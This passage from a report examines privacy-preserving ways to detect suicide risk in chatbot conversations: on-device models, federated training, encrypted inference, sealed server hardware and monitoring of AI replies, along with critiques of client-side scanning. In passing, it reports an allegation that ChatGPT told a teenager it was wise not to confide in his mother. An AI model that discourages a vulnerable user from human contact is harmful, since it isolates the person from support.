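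Cheon and colleagues' model is an American law that bars prosecutors from using records of drug and alcohol treatment against a patient without consent or a court order. The law exists so that people will seek treatment without fear of prosecution. Cheon and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, because a general chatbot is not a treatment programme.

In therapy, too, American courts have distinguished warning a potential victim from using a patient's words to prosecute him. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a postal worker had told therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor, and she was warned. A federal appeals court held that the duty to warn her did not free the therapists to testify against him in a criminal case. Another appeals court has left room for an exception for dangerous patients, so the question is not settled for therapists. Chatbot users have no privilege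 that keeps their conversations out of court, so a legislature would have to create one.

Review would not prevent every prosecution. Under the rules for treatment records, a judge can allow the records to be used to prosecute a patient for an extremely serious crime, including one that directly threatens someone's life, if other conditions are met. The Florida charge might meet those requirements.

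Review also would not prevent armed deputies from arriving, because it comes after the report. It would matter most to someone the police had visited and found harmless, with no weapon and no plan. That person would still have been reported for something they wrote in private, but would be much less likely to go to prison for it.

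## Technical designs that limit who can read the conversation

Legal limits on reporting and prosecution apply to conversations that a company's staff can already read. Engineers have tried to protect users earlier, by making the text unreadable to the company or by building detectors that need less of it. A detector can run on the user's phone, train on messages that never leave people's phones, work on encrypted text, or run inside server hardware that its operator cannot inspect. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these designs for detecting suicide risk in real chatbot conversations. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as classifying Reddit posts or spotting false health claims.

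### Detection on the user's own device

In the simplest design, the company installs a small language model on the user's phone. The model scores each message there, and the app uses the score to decide whether to ask a question or show a helpline. The score never has to leave the phone.

In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) built a prototype from Qwen-3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it on Reddit posts to classify stress, depression and suicide risk. The compressed model took up 2.33 GB and ran on an iPhone 15 Pro Max without an internet connection, using about 3 GB of memory. It matched two larger models on stress and depression but did much worse on suicide risk. The last column of the table below shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the most common answer.

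| Task | Menta | Larger models | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, or only depression | 60% | 68% and 72% | About 51% |
| Any sign of suicide risk, or none | 51% | 73% and 87% | About 78% |
| Which of five levels of risk | 35% | 40% and 48% | About 34% |

On the middle task, a program that labelled everyone as at risk would have easily beaten Menta. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues trained Menta to do equally well on every category, not to maximise overall accuracy. But 60% on a nearly even split between two categories is also poor, and the paper's conclusion wrongly lists suicidality among the model's strengths. Small models have improved since 2025, so a current one might do considerably better.

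Menta also handled long texts poorly. It could process about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, far less than months of conversation. It classified one long Reddit thread as showing suicidal behaviour when the writers were offering support and pleading with someone not to die. A chat with an AI also mixes two speakers, so a phone-based detector would have to be better at interpreting text from more than one person.

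Running the detector on the phone hides the conversation from the company only if the chatbot also runs on the phone or in sealed hardware. ChatGPT and Claude run on company servers, which receive every message, so detection on the phone would only avoid creating a company record that the user may be suicidal. Anyone who picks up the phone may also be able to see any record kept there. Several participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues worried more about this than about hackers.

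### Training a detector without collecting the text

A detector has to learn from examples, and the most realistic examples are private conversations. Federated learning is a way to use them without collecting them. The company sends its current model to many phones, and each phone adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) using the text stored there. The phones return the adjusted weights but not the text. The company then averages them, usually giving more influence to phones with more examples:

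new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from phone k, nₖ is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total number of examples. The company sends out the new model and repeats the process.

Federated training can lose very little accuracy. *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* used the records of 7,272 patients in Israel, split into two groups as if separate institutions held them. The federated model was almost identical to one trained on all the records together. Neither model predicted well. Both had an AUC of about 0.65, which means they ranked a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not about 65% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

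Those were medical records, which are tidier than chats. Khalil, Tawfik and Spruit (2024), in *Federated learning for privacy-preserving depression detection with multilingual language models*, used social media posts in five languages and found strong performance in most cases. They too simulated the separate devices rather than using real ones.

Returned weights can still reveal something about the text used to train them. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. *Benchmarking Differential Privacy and Federated Learning for BERT Models* (2021) found that the noise lowered accuracy. The loss was small in *FedMentor* (2025), which adapted language models to mental-health text. On its most strictly protected dataset, 92% of outputs were safe, compared with 96% for federated training without noise. Communication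 took between 50 and 173 MB, depending on model size.

Getting labels is a bigger obstacle for crisis detection. The Israeli records showed which patients later needed further drugs, but a phone holds only the messages and no record of whether their author was in danger. The app could ask users to label their own conversations, but people who hide suicidal thoughts would probably give false labels. Another limitation is that federated learning protects only the training data. A company could train a detector this way and still run it on its own servers and send every flag to the police.

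### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer, without ever learning either. Kaur, Cachet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval*, used it to classify health claims as real or fake:

1. The user's device converts the text into 1,324 numbers that represent its meaning and wording, and encrypts them with a key that never leaves the device.
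2. The server multiplies each encrypted number by one of the classifier's weights and adds up the results, which gives an encrypted score z.
3. The device decrypts z and converts it into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It labels the claim fake if p is at least 50%.

On 1,081 test items, the classifier was 97.1% accurate with or without encryption. Each item took about 122 milliseconds and used about 2.1 MB of data. Someone who sent 50 messages a day would use about 107 MB daily, which is practical on most connections.

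The encrypted step is only a small part of the work, however. The user's device must run two language models to produce the 1,324 numbers, so this is close to on-device detection with a secret final step. The secrecy helps a company keep people from learning how to evade its detector, but it is weak because the score is a simple weighted sum. Someone who could submit 1,325 well-chosen inputs could work out every weight.

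More complicated calculations are much slower. Kaur and colleagues also compared one encrypted query with 7,128 stored items, which took 5.2 seconds instead of 0.06 seconds. Before they optimised the method, the same comparison took 222 seconds and 6 GB of data. Running a whole chatbot on encrypted text would need far more computation.

Since only the user's device can decrypt the score, the company does not learn that anyone is at risk. Any alert would have to come from the device.

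### Sealed server hardware

Confidential computing uses processors that seal off part of a server's memory so that even the server's operator cannot read it. Before sending a message, the user's device requests a signed statement from the processor identifying the software running inside the sealed area. If that software matches what the company has published, the device encrypts the message so that only the sealed area can decrypt it. Models inside the sealed area process unencrypted text, so a large chatbot and a large crisis detector can both run there.

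Running a language model in confidential computing mode need not slow it much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that models on Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4% to 8% less text per second in this mode. For the newer B200 chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, but their 1% to 3% is not far from Chrapek and Copik's result.

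Meta already offers such a chatbot. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat, a mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in which Meta says it cannot read conversations and does not save them. In KSL's *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said that when a harmful topic comes up, the chatbot steers the user towards helpful information if it can, then refuses to answer, and eventually stops responding. He was not talking specifically about suicide, but silence would be a poor response to a suicidal user who had chosen this mode because they could not face telling a person.

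Incognito Chat also cannot follow risk that builds over several days. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases its context. Two months later, Meta launched parental alerts, which depend on reviewers who read every flagged chat. If teenagers can use Incognito Chat, the alerts presumably cannot cover what they write there.

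Users cannot check for themselves that the system keeps their chats private, so they depend on outside experts. Meta publishes logs that are supposed to let outsiders verify the system. TechRepublic reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of these logs in May 2026 and found that 30 had never advanced past their starting point and the other 10 had not been set up. This suggests that outsiders could not properly verify that Meta was unable to read users' chats, though it does not show that Meta could read them.

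OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers who do not want OpenAI to keep their data. It is closer to crisis detection because it looks for danger across related conversations. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. If the automated systems find signs of misuse, OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the text.

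The system looks for misuse, not suicide risk, but the same division could suit a therapy app built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI would learn only that some user was in serious danger, and the app's clinicians, who already have the conversation, could follow up.

Some of this protection depends on OpenAI's policy rather than the technology. In one version, OpenAI keeps encrypted text on its own systems and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". It also reserves the right to move particular customers, with notice, to an arrangement where staff can read flagged content.

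OpenAI has promised something similar for ChatGPT. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes its long-term plan to make messages inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". The plan keeps Altman's earlier exception, which lets people review threats to someone's life. OpenAI can do both only if the system can release a conversation when its software detects such a threat. A suicidal user's privacy would then depend mostly on the threshold at which the software flags a threat.

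### Reading less of the conversation

A company can also monitor its chatbot instead of its users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors built at Microsoft that examine only the AI's replies. The detectors check for eight behaviours that might harm a user over time, such as claiming to have emotions, encouraging the user to replace human relationships with the chatbot, or promising to agree with whatever the user says.

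The best version used a simple classifier to pick out suspicious replies and a large language model to judge them. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of its flags were correct, and it found 76% of the cases that a human annotator had marked. It flagged 1.5% of about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT's models, and the classifier cut the expensive language model's work by 97%. It was less precise on conversations from the companion app Replika, where about 76% of its flags were correct. Role-play may be one reason, since it is hard to tell whether a chatbot that narrates a hug is claiming to have a body.

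None of the eight behaviours is a sign that the user is suicidal, and Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge individual users. Their method is better suited to detecting harmful replies. The Raines allege that ChatGPT told their son it was wise not to open up to his mother, and a detector for replies that discourage human contact might have caught this without reading anything he wrote. It would not have helped the user who mentioned poor sleep while planning dinner, because a chatbot that overlooked the remark would reply with a recipe, which contains nothing to flag. Replies can also reveal what the user said, as in "I'm so sorry you're thinking about ending your life."

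Companies can also reduce how many real conversations their staff read when testing a detector. Akpinar and colleagues recommend testing on synthetic conversations and existing research datasets instead of routinely inspecting users' chats. Wang and colleagues chose synthetic conversations because real ones would have required collecting and sharing sensitive personal details.

Synthetic tests can show whether a detector recognises the kinds of danger its designers thought of. They would probably not include the code of shapes and colours that the Ash user invented for self-harm. They also cannot show how common danger is among real users, and Akpinar and colleagues caution that a detector's probability estimates may not carry over to real traffic. A company would still need some real conversations, preferably from users who had agreed to let clinicians read them.

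To count users in danger without identifying them, a company could adapt randomised response, a method that survey researchers have long used. Each phone runs a detector and privately flips a virtual coin. On heads it reports the detector's true result, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. If a share p of users is at risk and the detector is accurate, the share of phones reporting "yes" is:

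r = 0.25 + 0.5p, so p = 2r − 0.5

If 0.15% of users were at risk, 25.075% of phones would report "yes", but a user whose phone did so would have less than a 0.5% chance of being at risk. With 100 million phones, the company could estimate the 0.15% to within about 0.02 percentage points. With a million, the margin of error would be larger than the figure being estimated. The company could use the estimate to see whether a new version of a chatbot was making things worse, but not to help any individual user.

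### One user under four designs

The designs would handle the user with the dog differently. This person mentioned poor sleep and appetite in one conversation, and later asked about rehoming the dog and transferring the household bills. Suppose they write in a fourth conversation that they do not expect to be alive by the weekend.

Under **ordinary server monitoring with human review**, the company receives all four conversations but will connect them only if it has kept the mild early remarks, which OpenAI's safety summaries would probably leave out. A classifier flags the last message, a reviewer reads the conversation, and the company may alert someone.

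**Detection on the phone with an offer of help.** The phone can store even mild remarks without the company seeing them, which removes much of the privacy objection to tracking gradual change. A good enough model, though probably not one like Menta, could notice the pattern after the question about bills and ask the user directly about suicide. If the user dismisses the question, nobody else finds out.

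An app can detect signs of a crisis on the user's phone and alert a contact the user chose in advance, such as a sister. It first warns the user that it will send her a short notice in ten minutes unless they cancel. The delay helps screen out false alarms, which a human reviewer would otherwise do. A novelist writing about suicide would cancel the notice, but someone determined to die might cancel it too. OpenAI's Trusted Contact also lets users choose a contact, but it relies on staff who read the conversation.

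In this design, a large model runs inside sealed hardware that releases only a flag. The company stores all four conversations in encrypted form, and the model reads them inside the hardware. It is more likely to detect the pattern than a model on the phone. The company sees only "suicide risk, severe" and an account number, and has to decide how to respond.

| | Server with human review | Phone, offer of help | Phone, chosen contact | Sealed hardware, flag only |
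|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector reads | Messages and any linked history | Conversations on that phone | Conversations on that phone | Messages and encrypted history |
| Where | Company servers | The phone | The phone | A sealed part of a server |
| What remains afterwards | Text, score and review notes | Notes on the phone | Notes on the phone and the notice sent | Encrypted text and a readable flag |
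| Who can see the text | Reviewers, and courts that demand it | Anyone who can unlock the phone | Anyone who can unlock the phone | Nobody at the company, if the seal works |
| What it is likely to miss | Mild signs the company did not keep | Subtle signs, and chats on other devices | The same, and users who cancel or name nobody | Signs the model misses, with no reviewer to notice |
| Who can be told | Anyone the company can reach | Only people the user tells | The contact | Anyone the company can reach, but without details |

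The two phone designs assume that the chatbot also runs on the phone or in sealed hardware. Otherwise the company's servers still receive the text.

A design in which a model on the user's phone detects a crisis and asks the user about it exposes the least information, and would be the easiest to justify if small models were accurate enough. It would do little for someone like Sophie Rottenberg, whom ChatGPT had already referred to a helpline. Alerting a contact chosen by the user could help more people, but only those who had named one. Sealed hardware could make it possible to reach every user, even against their wishes.

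### Flags that nobody can check

Even when a system prevents people from reading conversations, the company must still decide whether to alert anyone, what threshold to use, and who should receive the alert. Restricting access also makes it harder to tell whether the company chose well. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts for fear of a call or a visit, as many did in Knorr and Ammerman's phone surveys, gains little from learning that only a machine read the message that led to a police visit.

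Sealing the system also makes false alarms harder to catch. In the earlier example of a million users, with 99% specificity, only about 12% of flagged users were at risk. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the false flags and kept all the true ones, that share would rise to about 57%. A sealed system without reviewers would need 99.9% specificity to reach the same share. A second model inside the sealed area could act as the reviewer, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, such as misreading fiction.

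An emergency dispatcher would have similar difficulties. The dispatcher will want to know what the person said, whether they have already harmed themselves and whether anyone else is in danger. A company that has only a category and a severity rating cannot answer these questions, so responders would arrive knowing less than they do after a call from a crisis line.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI when even its maker cannot see what users asked. Families could also lose evidence. The Raines and Laura Reiley learned what had happened from saved conversations, which Incognito Chat would not have kept.

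The most promising remedy is to let the user unlock the text. When the detector flags a conversation, the app could ask whether a counsellor may read the last few messages. Someone who agrees gets a better-informed response, and a novelist can explain that the flagged text is fiction. If the user refuses, the company could limit itself to offering help, or use a higher threshold before contacting anyone. Legislators would need to allow this. California's AB 1988, in the version the Assembly committee analysed, would require a person to read the messages after a second warning sign, which is impossible if nobody can decrypt them.

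### The case against scanning on devices

Security researchers have a more basic objection to detectors on phones. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Two months later, 14 experts in security and cryptography criticised such "client-side scanning" in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson et al., 2021). The paper addresses systems that search a device and reveal what they find to the authorities.

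They argued that a scanner built for one purpose can easily serve another. Apple planned to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but this limit was a policy, and a government could press the company to search for other material or in other places. Users would have trouble noticing the change. People with something to hide could also study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, while attackers could create harmless-looking files that trigger it. The scanner might therefore surveil everyone and still fail to catch the people it was meant for.

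These arguments apply with some force to crisis detection. A list of known images at least has fixed contents, but nobody can easily tell from a language model's weights what it detects. An update could make a detector of suicidal thoughts flag plans to get an abortion or join a protest instead, without changing how the app looks.

Apple replied that it would refuse government demands to search for anything else, and that its staff would review an account only after about 30 matches. It still abandoned the plan in December 2022. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials at Britain's cybersecurity and intelligence agencies, argued in a 2022 paper that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations if its designers dealt with the specific risks. Their employers have an interest in access to messages, but they were right that the danger depends on the details of the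 design.

The most important detail for crisis detection is whether the result leaves the phone. Apple kept a related feature that detects nude images in children's messages on the device, blurs them and offers advice. It had planned to notify the parents of children under 13 who viewed or sent such images, but dropped the notifications after critics warned that they could endanger some children. A crisis detector that only offers help resembles the feature Apple kept. One that also alerts a chosen contact sends information off the phone, although the user turns this on and can turn it off. If a law required the same detector to notify the police, it would become the kind of system that Abelson and colleagues warned about.

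Developers can make that change harder by publishing the detector's code and weights, restricting it to the chat app's own messages, and giving it no network access, so that a separate, visible part of the app has to send any notice. Publishing the weights would make the detector easier to evade, but this matters much less for suicide than for crime, since a person who wants to avoid an offer of help can close it.
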